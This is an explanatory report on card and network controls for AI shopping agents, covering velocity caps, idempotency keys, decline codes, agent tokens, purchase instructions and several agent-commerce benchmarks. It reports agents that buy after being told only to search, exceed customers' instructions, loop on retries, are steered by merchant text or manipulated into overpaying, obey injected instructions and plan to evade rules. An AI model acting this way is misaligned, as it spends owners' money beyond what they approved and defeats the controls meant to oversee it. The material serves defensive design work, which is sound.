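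A velocity cap can't prevent the first wrong purchase, such as Fowler's eggs, which were a single order. The payment count can also lag, as a spending total can, so several payments within a few seconds may exceed the cap.

### When the payment succeeds and the agent doesn't know

Retry loops, the most common fault in Khan's catalogue, can also affect purchases. A loop can start after a successful payment. For example, the agent submits an order and the issuer approves the payment, but the shop's confirmation page times out. The agent's software records a failure, and the agent submits the order again.

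The issuer receives a series of payment requests, each for a normal amount from a permitted merchant, and cannot tell from them that the owner wanted only one order. A cap of three payments an hour allows the first three and blocks the fourth.

That refusal may not end the loop, because an agent instructed to complete the order may respond to a genuine decline by trying again. Once an hour has passed since the first payment, the cap allows another, and the agent can go on making three payments an hour. The owner should therefore treat the first refusal under a velocity cap as an alarm. According to Lithic's *Authorization Rules*, Lithic notifies the card programme of a payment even when a rule has declined it, so the business's software could freeze the card as soon as that notice arrives.

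For a one-off purchase, a single-use card limits a retry loop to one payment, provided the agent can't create another card. Stripe offers single-use cards through its lifecycle controls.

### Idempotency keys

A merchant can also prevent the duplicate itself if it can tell that two requests are for the same purchase. An idempotency key is a label that makes this possible. It works as follows:

1. The agent's software creates a key for the purchase and saves it before sending anything.
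2. It sends the key with the payment request.
3. The merchant, or the company that processes its payments, charges the card and stores the result under that key.
4. If the confirmation goes missing, the software sends the request again with the same key.
5. The merchant finds the stored result and returns it without charging the card again.

Each purchase needs its own idempotency key, which the software sends again with every retry of that purchase. If the software generates a new key for every request, the merchant treats each retry as a new order. If it reuses an old key for a second purchase that the owner does want, the merchant returns the result of the first purchase and doesn't ship the second.

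Two payments for one item and two purchases of the same item can be identical in amount, seller and timing. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul, 2026), a test of fraud detection for agents that spend money, therefore gives each intended purchase its own identifier. Using these identifiers, Srivastava and Paul's check for duplicate charges flagged 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent had accidentally paid twice.

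Idempotency keys have been compared to the trace numbers in card messages. A trace number would not normally help the issuer recognize a retry, because when an agent goes through the checkout again, the merchant sends a new request with a new number.

Keys are most useful when the agent pays through a merchant's API. An agent that clicks through an ordinary web checkout usually can't set one, so it relies on the shop to recognise a repeated order. It is better off checking for the first order in the shop's order history, or for a confirmation email, before buying again. A key also works only with the merchant that received it, so it can't prevent a duplicate if the agent gives up on one shop and orders from another.

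The business that owns the card can build something similar on the issuer's side. If it creates a card for each order and writes the order number in the card's notes, its live approval server can refuse a second payment for that order, even if the agent has switched merchants. The server also refuses a legitimate second payment when a merchant bills one order in two parts.

### How often agents pay twice

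*Agentic Commerce Bench* includes rates for failed payments and retries, which give a rough idea of how duplicates could build up.

| Step | Rate | Out of 1,000 payments | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment fails | 20.3% | 203 | Measured in real payments |
| The agent retries it | 70% of failures | 142 | No measurement given |
| The retry has a new key, so the agent pays twice | 65% of retries | 92 | No measurement given |

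Only the first rate is based on a stated measurement. Srivastava and Paul took their settlement figures from 1,068 real payments, about 217 of which would have failed at that rate. They require a declared source for every constant in the benchmark, but don't report how often real agents retried or reused a key. The other two rates are best treated as assumptions, and the result depends heavily on them. If agents reused the key in 90% of retries instead of 35%, double payments would fall from 92 to 14.

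The last step also assumes that every payment that appeared to fail had taken the money. If a payment had taken no money, a retry with a new key would complete the purchase without paying twice. If half of the apparently failed payments had taken no money, about 46 of the 1,000 would be double payments.

The measured failure rate may not describe agents in general. Six agents made the payments, and one of them made 81.6%, so a fault in one customer's software could account for much of the failure rate.

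The agents paid through x402, not by card. In this protocol, an online service quotes a price and the agent pays before it receives anything. The payments are irreversible, and the median was $0.007, so 92 duplicates at that price would cost about 64 cents. The same number of duplicate $80 card purchases would cost $7,360, but there is no evidence that card payments fail, or that agents repeat them, at these rates.

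The duplicates in the model are pairs of payments rather than long loops, so a velocity cap of three payments an hour would let most of them through. Idempotency keys protect better against an occasional duplicate, while a cap limits the damage when an agent repeats a purchase many times. An owner who wants the card to catch pairs could use Marqeta's option to apply a cap to a single merchant, and allow one payment per day at each supplier. The card would then also refuse a legitimate second order from the same supplier that day.

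### When the issuer declines every attempt

An agent can also get stuck retrying a payment that keeps being declined, perhaps because the agent has an old expiry date, the card has reached its limit, or the merchant isn't on the card's allowlist. A velocity cap may never stop these retries. Marqeta doesn't count declined authorizations, and Lithic probably doesn't either, since it bases its caps on authorized and settled payments.

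The owner loses no money while the attempts fail, but to a merchant the loop looks like card testing, in which a fraudster repeatedly submits a stolen number to find out whether it works. TD's *Excessive Transaction Attempts, PCN Compliance Integrity Fees and Advice Decline Fees* (2026), a Canadian bank's notice to merchants, says that such attempts often arrive at regular intervals within seconds of each other. TD advises merchants to block cards with many attempts, for example to prevent ten declines on one card within 24 hours. A looping agent could therefore get its owner's card blocked at a supplier the business needs.

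A later attempt may also succeed, for example because the card's limit has reset overnight or the owner has added money to the account. PayPal's *April 2025 RELEASE GUIDE* says that Visa raised its limit on retries from 15 to 20 because issuers were approving more payments after the fifteenth. If the agent has bought the item elsewhere before a retry succeeds, the owner pays for two.

The merchant may also retry a declined payment. For subscriptions and other recurring payments, Mastercard has codes that advise a merchant to retry after one hour to ten days when the account is short of funds. If the agent pays for a failed renewal with another card, the merchant's retry on the first card could still go through later.

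### What the card networks charge for repeated attempts

Visa and Mastercard both limit how often a merchant can resubmit a declined payment. Visa sorts decline codes into four categories. Category 1 means the issuer will never approve the payment, Category 2 means the issuer can't approve it now, and Category 3 means some of the details are wrong. Category 4 contains the generic codes. The table gives the limits and US fees listed in PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties*.

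| Kind of decline | Retries permitted | Fee for each retry beyond that |
|---|---|---|
| Visa, Category 1 | None | $0.10, or $0.25 across borders |
| Visa, Categories 2 to 4 | 20 in 30 days | $0.10, or $0.25 across borders |
| Mastercard, codes such as "lost card" and "expired card" | None for the same payment with the same card details | No set fee, but Mastercard may investigate |
| Mastercard, advice to the merchant not to try again | None for 30 days | $0.03 |
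| Mastercard, other declines | 10 in 24 hours and 35 in 30 days | $0.50 |

*Changes to Visa system integrity fees* (2026), a notice from the payment company Checkout.com, says that Visa's fee for retries between regions rose from $0.15 to $0.25 on 25 April 2026. Unlike PayPal, the notice says Visa charges for Category 3 declines only after a merchant has had more than 25,000 of them in 30 days, so a single agent typing the wrong security code would be unlikely to trigger the fee.

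The fees can add up for the merchant. Suppose an agent submits the same order to one shop every minute for a day, and the issuer declines all 1,440 attempts with a code that permits retries. On a Visa card, the first attempt and 20 retries are free, and the other 1,419 cost $141.90. On a Mastercard, 1,429 retries are over the daily limit and cost $714.50.

But the agent's owner doesn't pay these fees, and the agent has no reason to know about them. The limits also don't make the network block the extra attempts, so they work only if the merchant refuses further orders from that card. A large shop's software may do this, but a small shop's may not.

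The counting rules also leave gaps. Mastercard's limits of 10 and 35 apply to attempts on the same card, at the same merchant, for the same amount. An agent that changes the total by switching to faster delivery after a decline starts a new count. An agent that tries the declined card at five different shops isn't retrying under this definition. TabaPay's *Important Updates to Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC) Program Standards* explains that since 1 January 2026, changing the amount no longer lets merchants in the US and Canada avoid the fee tied to Mastercard's "do not try again" advice.

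### Which code a card control sends

The merchant's response depends on the decline code it receives, and the codes that best fit a card control allow retries. PayPal gives an issuer's velocity controls as an example of a Category 2 decline. The same category includes the codes for exceeding an amount limit and for payments that the issuer or cardholder has blocked. A merchant can therefore retry a payment declined under a velocity cap up to 20 times in 30 days without a fee.

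Allowing a retry makes sense when a velocity cap blocks a payment, since the same payment might be acceptable an hour later, but less sense when the owner has deliberately left the merchant off an allowlist. In April 2025, Visa introduced a code for payments blocked by the cardholder, but *Card Network Mandates*, from the card processor Galileo, tells clients not to expect it.

A stronger code can cause the opposite problem. *Changes to Visa response codes* (2026), also from Checkout.com, says that code 57, "transaction not permitted to cardholder", became a "never approve" code on 25 October 2026. If a processor sent that code whenever an agent reached its hourly cap, the merchant would have to refuse the card permanently, even for a legitimate order the next day. Visa recognised this risk when it moved four other codes out of Category 1. Its *Updates to Rules for Declined Transaction Resubmission*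 (2020) warned that a ban on retries could lose the merchant a sale or lead the customer to pay another way. An agent might likewise switch to a second card. Owners should ask their processor which code each control sends.

### Stopping the attempts

A velocity cap may not count declines, so something else has to count them. The simplest place to do this is the agent's payment tool, which can allow one retry after a technical error and none after a decline. This only works for payments that go through the tool, and it fails if the tool loses its record of earlier attempts.

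The business can keep a separate count using the notices from its card processor and, for example, freeze the card after three declines in ten minutes. At Lithic, a live approval server is not enough for this, because Lithic's rules run first and the server never receives the requests they decline. The business also has to count the notices of declined payments.

Freezing the card keeps the agent's further orders from succeeding when a limit resets. It doesn't stop the agent from submitting them or cancel payments that the issuer has already approved.

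If the agent pays with a token instead of the card number, deleting the token can send the merchant a clearer signal. Yemi-Olatunji (2026), in *Visa response code reclassification*, explains that issuers used to return a generic decline when someone tried to use a token deleted because of fraud, a lost card or a closed account. They now return the code for a closed account, so the merchant knows that no retry will work. Deletion is permanent, so it suits an agent that the owner intends to shut down rather than pause for ten minutes.

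The agent also needs to know why a payment failed. A checkout page may show only "card declined", which could mean a mistyped number or a limit reached. The card's owner can get a better explanation. Lithic lets businesses name their rules and includes the name in its record of a declined payment. A business could name a rule "Hourly cap reached: stop and report" and have its software pass that message to the agent. The freeze is still useful because the agent might ignore the message.

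### Honest bursts

Legitimate purchases often come close together. An agent that books flights for five colleagues may need to make five payments in ten minutes. One that pays suppliers may be idle for weeks and then pay a dozen invoices on the last day of the month. A cap of three payments an hour would interrupt both.

A single order can also count as several transactions. If a shop sends five items in separate parcels and requests a new authorization for each, a cap of three allows the first three and blocks the last two. The owner receives part of the order, and the agent may respond by placing the whole order again.

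Some merchants avoid this by getting approval for the total once and collecting the money in parts. Mastercard has a procedure for this for online purchases with Maestro debit cards in Brazil. The issuer approves the full amount, and the merchant can claim it in one or more parts within seven days. The order would count as one payment under a cap on authorizations, however many parcels the merchant sent. The agent can't tell from the checkout page which method a shop uses, so a trial order is the most reliable way to find out.

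Even purchases that don't come in bursts will sometimes exceed a tight cap. Suppose an agent makes one purchase an hour on average, at random times. It would attempt more than three purchases in about one hour out of 53, so a cap of three would interrupt it about once every seven working days. A cap of five would interrupt it about once in 1,700 hours, or 210 working days. Real purchases tend to cluster, so they would hit either cap more often than this. On a card with an $80 limit per authorization, the higher cap raises the most the agent can spend in an hour from $240 to $400. For many owners, fewer interruptions would justify the higher maximum.

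Two caps can work better than one. An owner could allow five payments in any hour and 12 in any 24 hours. The hourly cap would allow most bursts, while the daily cap would limit an overnight loop to $960 on the same card. When several of Lithic's rules apply to a payment, the most restrictive one takes precedence, so the daily cap would still block payments that the hourly cap allows.

A filter can also allow for a known burst of purchases. The business could set a tight cap on office supplies and a looser one on airlines, so that it can book a group's flights without raising the cap on everything else. Giving each month-end invoice its own card, as in Mercoa's guide, keeps the invoices from counting toward the same cap.

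Lithic's velocity caps can only decline a payment. Some of its other rules can require the cardholder to confirm one, so an owner who would rather review purchases over the cap than refuse them needs that kind of rule instead. Lithic also sells backtesting, which runs a proposed rule against past transactions. A business could use it to see how many legitimate bursts of purchases a cap would have interrupted, but purchases that employees made by hand may be a poor guide to how quickly an agent buys.

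## Agent tokens and purchase instructions held by the network

Spend limits, category rules, allowlists and velocity caps apply to every payment on a card until someone changes them. A purchase instruction is a customer-approved record of what an agent may buy, and it usually covers one purchase. The card network can compare the agent's payment with that record.

Suppose a company's travel card allows $350 per authorization and $1,500 a month at airlines. An employee asks an AI agent to book one flight from Austin to Chicago for up to $350, but the agent books it four times at $340. The card's limits allow all four bookings, which total $1,360. A purchase instruction held by the network for a single flight should allow only the first booking.

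The agent pays with an agent token, its own substitute card number. American Banker's *Stripe advances security for agentic commerce* compares agent tokens to the tokens that already replace card numbers saved at online shops. The agent never has the real card number, so the owner can cancel the token and keep the card. The token identifies the agent, and the purchase instruction held by the network limits what the agent can buy.

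### Visa Intelligent Commerce, step by step

Visa announced its system for agent payments, Visa Intelligent Commerce, in April 2025. In June 2026 it embedded its payment network in ChatGPT, according to WTOP News' *Visa plugs its payment network into ChatGPT* (2026). Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) and Visa's instructions for new developers describe most of the process:

1. Registration: the company that provides the agent registers it with Visa, which must approve the company before the agent can make live payments.
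2. Card enrolment: the customer adds a card, and Visa creates a token for it. The token becomes active once the customer has verified their identity.
3. Approval: the customer tells the agent what to buy and confirms with a passkey, a credential stored on their phone or computer.
4. Instruction: the agent sends the approved instruction to Visa, which returns an ID number for it.
5. Choice: the agent shows the customer products that match, and the customer picks a product and a card.
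6. Credential request: the agent asks Visa for the token, giving the instruction's ID, the total price, and the merchant's name, country and web address. Visa checks the agent's digital signature, which shows that the request comes from a registered agent.
7. Payment: the agent pays the merchant with the token, and the merchant requests authorization as usual.
8. Confirmation: the agent reports the completed purchase to Visa.

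A passkey works for one card on one device. When the customer sets it up, the issuer can ask for extra proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message. Afterwards the customer can approve purchases on that device without involving the issuer, so the issuer may not know about a purchase until the authorization arrives.

Some agents connect to Visa through an intermediary that holds one Visa identifier for all the agents it serves. The intermediary has to label each request with the right agent, so Visa partly relies on the intermediary to identify the agent.

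### What the instruction contains

Every Visa instruction must include a maximum amount, an expiry time and a text description. The merchant's name and the quantity are optional. Visa labels the merchant field "preferred merchant name", which suggests a preference rather than an allowlist.

Visa's sample instruction is so loose that it is closer to a standing rule than to approval for one purchase. The customer's prompt is "Authorize payment to Best Buy", but the merchant and quantity fields are blank, the maximum is $10,000 and the instruction repeats weekly. If the maximum applies to each payment, an agent could spend $100,000 in ten weeks.

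The credential request can also list each product's name, quantity and price, which would give Visa more detail than an ordinary authorization does. But the agent supplies the list, so an agent that has confused two products could describe the wrong one as the right one. The amount in the authorization is more reliable because it comes from the merchant.

The agent can also update an instruction, for example when the customer agrees to a higher limit. Visa requires each update to include details of how and when the customer's identity was verified. Unless Visa requires a new approval for each update, the agent could reuse an old one to raise its own limit.

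### Where Visa checks the payment

The developer guide says the instruction lets Visa verify that the agent is following the customer's wishes, but it doesn't specify which system enforces the maximum. Mark Nelsen, Visa's global head of consumer products, gave the clearest account in PYMNTS's *Visa Gives AI Shopping Agents ‘Intelligent Commerce’ Superpowers*. He said Visa loads the instruction into VisaNet and sends the payment to the issuer if everything matches. According to PYMNTS, customers can set spending limits and merchant categories, or require the agent to ask before it pays.

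If the system works as Nelsen described, Visa can refuse a payment before the issuer sees it, as it does with its controls for business cards. But the interview took place about four months before the pilot version of the developer guide came out, so a developer should confirm the behaviour with a test payment above the maximum.

The timing of the check matters because the price can change after Visa releases the token. If Visa checked only the credential request, an agent with a $120 maximum could request a token for a $100 order, and the merchant could then charge $140. Checking the merchant's amount at authorization would let Visa refuse the $140 charge.

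### Mastercard, Stripe and Google

Mastercard's equivalent, Agent Pay, ties an agent to an individual cardholder using the same token system that protects mobile payments, according to American Banker's *Banks need to be at the table*. This link identifies whose agent is paying, but not what the customer asked it to buy.

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent, a draft specification, is meant to add a signed record of the customer's request. A digital signature shows who approved a record and whether anyone has changed it since. The record can't stop a payment unless the network, the issuer or another party checks it before approving the payment.

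Mastercard also has a version called Agent Pay for Machines, for software that buys from other software. American Banker's *Is the agentic payments wave leaving banks behind?* gives the example of a small business whose agent buys a web domain and hosting within a budget. Mastercard expects very large numbers of very small payments, too many for anyone to approve each one with a passkey, so the budget has to serve as a standing spend limit.

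Stripe's Shared Payment Token is narrower than a general agent token because it works for only one seller. Stripe issues the token and can presumably refuse a charge outside the token's limits before the seller requests authorization.

A business can create a Shared Payment Token from one of its own Stripe cards, and the card's rules should then apply along with the token's. For example, a token might allow $60 at one seller and draw on a card with a $500 monthly limit. The token's limit would block a $75 charge, and the card's limit would block a $60 charge if only $40 remained for the month.

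Stripe has extended its tokens to include Visa's and Mastercard's agent tokens, so limits at both Stripe and a card network could apply to a single purchase.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a common format for records that agents, merchants and payment companies exchange. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes its main parts as signed "mandates" for the checkout and the payment, plus receipts. A mandate serves much the same purpose as a purchase instruction. AP2 doesn't approve card payments, so a mandate can stop a payment only if the merchant, a payment company or the issuer checks the mandate and refuses the payment.

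A payment can match its mandate and still leave the buyer with something unsafe. In one of Zhu and Wang's examples, an agent has permission to spend $20 on a rented computer with read-only access. The order, price and delivery receipt are valid, but the provider supplies a computer with administrator access. Checking the payment can't reveal the problem, because the amount and the seller are correct.

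The table separates the limits that can stop a payment from the records that mainly help people work out afterwards what happened.

| Scheme | What can stop the payment | What mainly serves as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | An invalid agent signature; the maximum amount and any category limit, if VisaNet checks them as Nelsen described | The written description, the product list and the agent's confirmation |
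| Mastercard Agent Pay | An invalid or cancelled token | The signed record in Verifiable Intent, unless someone checks it before approval |
| Stripe's Shared Payment Token | Limits on the seller, amount and currency | The agent's explanation of the purchase, which a Link customer sees before approving |
| Google's AP2 | A mismatch with the mandate, if a company handling the payment checks for one | Signed mandates and receipts |

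### A vague instruction

In one of Visa's examples, a customer gives the agent a list of back-to-school supplies and asks it to buy them all for under $100. If the agent spends $95 on notebooks and buys nothing else, the payment is still below the maximum. The written description includes the missing items, but the authorization shows only a total.

The network can enforce a detail in a purchase instruction only if that detail appears in the payment data, as the amount and the merchant do. Another of Visa's sample customers wants men's black running shoes in size 10.5, with good reviews, for up to $150. The network can check the amount, but an authorization for size 9 shoes looks the same as one for size 10.5. The other details still help the agent search and would help a person judge the purchase later.

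It may also be unclear whether the customer wants to buy anything. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a customer who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway, using access to the shop that the customer may have granted weeks earlier. The shop accepts the order because the instruction not to buy never left the agent provider's systems.

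A scheme that requires an approved instruction for every purchase should prevent this, because the agent can't get a token without one. The protection fails if the agent can use a card saved at the shop, as the agent that bought Fowler's eggs did.

The agent could still misread "find" as "buy" and ask the customer to approve a purchase. Fortune's article recommends turning the request into explicit limits that the customer approves before the agent starts, such as 15 minutes of searching and no purchase. This works only if the customer reads the limits before approving them with a fingerprint.

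### A price that changes at checkout

If the running shoes cost $140 but tax and delivery bring the total to $158, the payment exceeds the $150 maximum and Visa should refuse it. The agent then has to ask the customer to approve a higher limit. The delay is a small inconvenience for shoes, but an agent trying to buy concert tickets overnight could lose them while the customer sleeps. A $165 maximum would avoid the delay for the shoes, but it would also let the agent choose a more expensive pair.

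A price increase below the maximum is harder to catch. Suppose the customer chooses a $100 pair from the agent's list, and the merchant raises the price to $145 before the agent pays. The payment is still within the $150 limit. To stop it, Visa would have to compare the authorization with the $100 in the credential request, and the developer guide doesn't say whether it does.

Approving an exact total, as customers of Meta's Muse do, avoids this problem, but a harmless change, such as 50 cents more for delivery, could require another approval. An exact total suits a single order with a known price, while a maximum is more practical when the agent has to shop around.

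Neither approach prevents a charge from growing after authorization.

### A signed purchase that a merchant's text steered

Text on a merchant's page can lead an agent to choose a more expensive product, add an unnecessary extra or treat a poor match as the best one. Mastercard cites a viral video in which someone manipulated a shopping agent into agreeing to pay $400 for a loaf of bread. A purchase instruction with a $10 maximum would have stopped that payment, but would still have let the agent pay $9 for a loaf when a suitable one cost $4.

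The $9 purchase would pass every identity check because the agent is registered, the customer used their own passkey, and the merchant is genuine. The signature proves that the customer approved the instruction, but not that the agent followed it well.

A customer who approves only the general instruction may not see the product until it arrives. Under Visa's developer guide, the customer picks from the agent's list before the agent pays, and so has another chance to notice a problem. But the merchant's text may already have influenced the list, for example by causing the agent to leave out the cheaper loaf.

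Naming a permitted seller in the instruction can prevent another site from diverting the purchase to a different seller, if the network enforces the name and matches it correctly. It can't protect the customer from misleading text on the permitted seller's site. Software outside the agent could compare the price with other shops' prices before the agent requests a token. This would catch an inflated price but not a poor product sold at a normal price.

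### JPMorgan's block on ordinary card numbers

Agent tokens protect a customer only if the agent uses them, and some customers give an agent their ordinary card number instead. Visa says it has partnered with more than 100 companies to connect agents to its system, but that number doesn't show how many purchases agents make through the system. In April 2026, *American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026) described the use of agents for purchases as still relatively limited.

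In November 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that JPMorgan Chase was blocking agents that tried to shop with a customer's card number. Agents were already using cards from Bank of America, Capital One and Citigroup, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026), which summarized the Journal's report. An agent might therefore be able to use one of a customer's cards but not another.

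Banks had already raised several concerns about agents:

- Exposed card details: a coalition of global banks warned in September 2026 that shopping agents could expose customers' card details and weaken payment security, as Revell (2026), in *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*, reported. The banks also said that agents were developing faster than consumer protections and industry standards.
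- Weaker fraud checks: American Banker warns that banks could face more fraud if they approve agents' payments with less reliable information about risk.
- Unclear responsibility: Lozanoff of J.P. Morgan Payments told Tearsheet, a trade publication, that there were no clear answers yet about who is responsible when an agent follows instructions but produces an unwanted result.

JPMorgan didn't give these general concerns as its reasons for the block, but they fit a policy aimed at shared card numbers. An ordinary card number doesn't identify the agent or show what the customer approved. J.P. Morgan told Tearsheet that detailed customer consent and explicit limits could make responsibility clearer, and a purchase instruction can provide both.

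JPMorgan and other large banks have also restricted agents that use customers' online banking logins. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that these banks let outside agents view accounts but not move money on their own. Axios reported that some agents appeared to have exceeded customers' instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify that, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The Axios report is therefore weak evidence of how often agents exceed instructions. It also concerns bank logins, which can expose far more than a card number.

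### Objections to the block

A block on ordinary card numbers stops careful agents as well as careless ones, and it overrides the customer's choice of card. In a PYMNTS survey, 52% of consumers wanted to choose how to pay when an agent was about to make a $300 purchase. The survey didn't cover bank blocks, but it suggests that many customers would object if an agent couldn't use their preferred card.

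The block may also move purchases elsewhere without making them safer. A customer could give the agent another bank's card number, which the agent could misuse in the same way. Stripe offers a better alternative by paying merchants with a one-time virtual card. This keeps the customer's number from the agent, and the authorization doesn't go to JPMorgan. But merchants complain that these cards count as commercial cards and cost more to accept, according to PYMNTS.

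Visa warns in *Designing for autonomous payments* (2026) that banks that ignore agents could struggle to stay relevant as agents begin to choose which bank's products people use. Visa earns money from card payments and sells a system for agents, so it has an interest in persuading banks to take part.

Agents that use ordinary card numbers may also be hard to recognise. EMVCo, which maintains technical standards for card payments, lists a marker for agent transactions as a possible future feature, according to Digital Transactions (2026). Without a standard marker, a bank probably has to infer from other signs that an agent is paying, and could block a person by mistake or fail to detect an agent.

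American Express, which runs a card network and also issues cards, has tried to attract agents to its own system. Its *The next generation of commerce* (2026) says the company plans to cover eligible customers for an agent's errors if the agent is registered and sends the customer's authenticated request. The company is also developing a way for agents to send it the contents of the shopping basket, which would help with purchases of the wrong item. As of April 2026, it had not finished the specifications for the basket or for registering agents.

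JPMorgan may also be moving towards an approved way for agents to use its cards. In December 2026, PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Talks With LLMs to Embed Cards in AI Agents* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the bank was in talks with leading technology companies to let their agents use Chase cards. If the talks succeed, customers could pay with their Chase cards through those agents even if JPMorgan continues to block agents that enter an ordinary card number.

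## Bad purchases that every card rule lets through

Umoh's *Mastercard wants AI agents to shop for you* gives the example of an agent that keeps to its budget but books a nonrefundable flight on the wrong day. Suppose a company asks its agent to fly an employee from Austin to Chicago on 12 March, and the agent books a $340 ticket for 12 April instead. The company's card allows $350 per authorization and works only at this airline, and the agent pays once. The spend limit, category rule, merchant allowlist and velocity cap all let the payment through. A purchase instruction that specifies only one flight at up to $350 would also allow it.

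The authorization sent to the issuer doesn't include the employee's flight date. Stripe lists the departure time, the airports and whether the ticket is refundable among the optional details that merchants can send at clearing. If the airline sends them, the company's software could detect the wrong date, but only after the agent has bought the ticket. Stripe's field for item descriptions holds only 26 characters, so "Men's running shoes, size 10.5" would lose the size.

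Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* (May 2026) distinguishes between a payment that is technically authorized and one that reflects what the user intended. It gives an example of how a future token could enforce the difference. If a supplier offered a restaurant group's agent a discounted bundle of vegetables, knives, glassware and spirits, the token would approve the vegetables and block the rest. An ordinary authorization gives the issuer no way to approve some items in a purchase and block others.

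### The wrong item from the right seller

Agents often make mistakes that don't show up in an order's total. In *ComboShoppingBench*'s budget shopping tasks, they failed most often on requirements that linked several items, followed by requirements about quantity. An agent might buy a printer and a cartridge that doesn't fit it, or five chairs for a table that seats six. Both orders could come from an allowed shop and cost less than the limit.

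Some agents also buy without confirming details or after the shopper has said no. Such purchases made up nearly 80% of Claude 4 Sonnet's errors at the buying step in *ShopSimulator* (2026), a test of shopping assistants. This figure doesn't show how often the agent made these errors, and newer models may be more careful.

### An inflated price below the limit

A spend limit high enough to allow for legitimate price changes also lets a seller overcharge up to that limit, as with the running shoes whose price rose before the agent paid.

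*Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 models on 80 payment tasks with simulated sellers. Nine models fell for a seller's trap at least once, and repeat charges and quotes above the list price made up 79% of these cases. Three models passed 79 of the 80 tasks without payment or budget errors, so the choice of model matters a lot.

Chen and colleagues also estimated how much money each model wasted, from $21.00 of every $100 for Claude Fable 5.2 to $70.80 for GPT-6 Luna. These estimates include the cost of failed tasks and incomplete research answers, so they overstate the loss from high prices alone. The agents paid in USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, rather than by card.

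An agent can also overpay because it negotiates badly. In December 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold goods for 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. Anthropic's *Project Deal* reports 186 deals totalling just over $4,000. In a parallel experiment, Anthropic secretly varied the model that represented each person, and those with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 got worse outcomes than those with Claude Opus 4.5. The people with Haiku didn't realise this, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*. The average deal was worth about $22, so a buyer could overpay by a wide margin and stay well within the $100 budget.

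### A worse product than the one ordered

Some purchases go wrong only after payment. A seller might charge for a new laptop and send a refurbished one, or charge for a premium data service and supply the basic version. The amount and the seller were correct when the issuer approved the payment.

A person who unpacks the laptop may notice the problem, but with a data service, the agent may be the only one that looks at the result. If the agent can't tell the basic version from the premium one, it may keep buying.

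### Steering at a permitted merchant

A shop can influence an agent without hiding commands in its pages. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) built nine simulated marketplaces and asked agents to buy products there. Each of the 52 main tasks had exactly one best product. Each marketplace had two versions with the same products and prices, but only one version used common sales techniques to promote products other than the best one. The eight techniques included sponsored placement, scarcity messages, preselected extras and costs revealed late.

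Agents from five model families bought the best product in 78.6% of attempts without the techniques and 17.3% with them, although the sites gave no false information. When Li and colleagues changed only the position of one inferior product, moving it to a sponsored slot near the top of the results, agents' purchases of it rose from 0 to 48 out of 60 attempts.

In a catalogue with 88 pages of results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never bought the best match for the user in 50 attempts. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought something that met the user's firm requirements. If one of those requirements was a price below $1,000, a card with a $1,000 limit would have approved the purchase.

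Li and colleagues ran a stress test with all eight techniques switched on at once, so their results don't estimate how often agents fail on real sites. In the smaller general shop with the techniques on, raising Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate from 51.7% to 90.0%.

Sometimes a merchant's page doesn't give the agent enough information to judge the price. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of merchants' websites, describes an agent that has read everything on a page and still can't tell whether a stay fits the budget. Suppose the agent has $200 for the stay and books a $180 room, and the hotel charges a separate $35 fee on arrival. A limit of $200 per authorization would allow both payments, even though they total $215.

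### Small purchases that add up

An agent might buy a $12 market report every day, even though nobody reads it, because nobody told it to stop. Card limits of $20 per authorization and $500 per month would allow 30 of these purchases in a month, for a total of $360. The monthly limit caps the loss, but the issuer can't tell that the reports go unread.

An agent can also split a large purchase to stay within its per-authorization limit. If that limit is $150, the agent might buy four $100 quarterly software plans instead of a $400 annual licence. A monthly limit of $500 would allow all four.

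### What *Agentic Commerce Bench* tested

Fraud detection software looks for suspicious patterns in payments, including some that only show up across several payments. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (Srivastava and Paul), the source of the retry figures discussed earlier, tested how well such software works on agents.

They generated artificial payment sessions from data on 1,647 service operations and 1,068 real payments. Each session is a series of actions by one agent, with the agent's stated reasons and the result of each payment. Some sessions were clean, and others contained one of 20 classes of attack or fault in four families: broken rules, attempts to evade rules, fraud by genuine sellers, and faults in the agent itself.

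Srivastava and Paul tuned the detectors on clean sessions, allowing the software to send up to 10% of those sessions for review. In the main test, the software flagged 6.5% of clean sessions. If it flags attacks at about the same rate, it does no better than chance.

The table lists the classes by family, and asterisks mark the eight at chance level. The last column gives the nearest card rule for each class, but the benchmark didn't test these rules.

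| Class | Sessions flagged | Nearest card rule |
|---|---|---|
| Payment over the agent's limit | 90% | Spend limit |
| Excess velocity | 11% | Velocity cap |
| Purchase outside the agent's field | 3%* | MCC restriction |
| Substituted payee | 6%* | Merchant allowlist |
| Reused idempotency key | 96% | None |
| Mismatched identity | 100% | Agent token |
| Payments that creep upwards | 89% | Spend limit |
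| Large payment split into small ones | 53% | Spend limit over a period |
| Rotation among payees | 0%* | Merchant allowlist |
| Service laundering (disguising what a payment is for) | 6%* | None |
| Overcharging | 3%* | Exact-amount rule |
| Different prices for different buyers | 6%* | None |
| Invented fee | 0%* | Exact-amount rule |
| Costs revealed late | 43% | Exact-amount rule |
| Seller that provokes repeat payments | 100% | Single-use card |
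| Cheaper version delivered | 4%* | None |
| Agent obeys an injected instruction | 38% | Depends on the payment |
| Agent plans to evade a rule | 72% | Depends on the payment |
| Agent's action contradicts its stated intention | 59% | Depends on the payment |
| Poisoned tool description | 35% | Depends on the payment |

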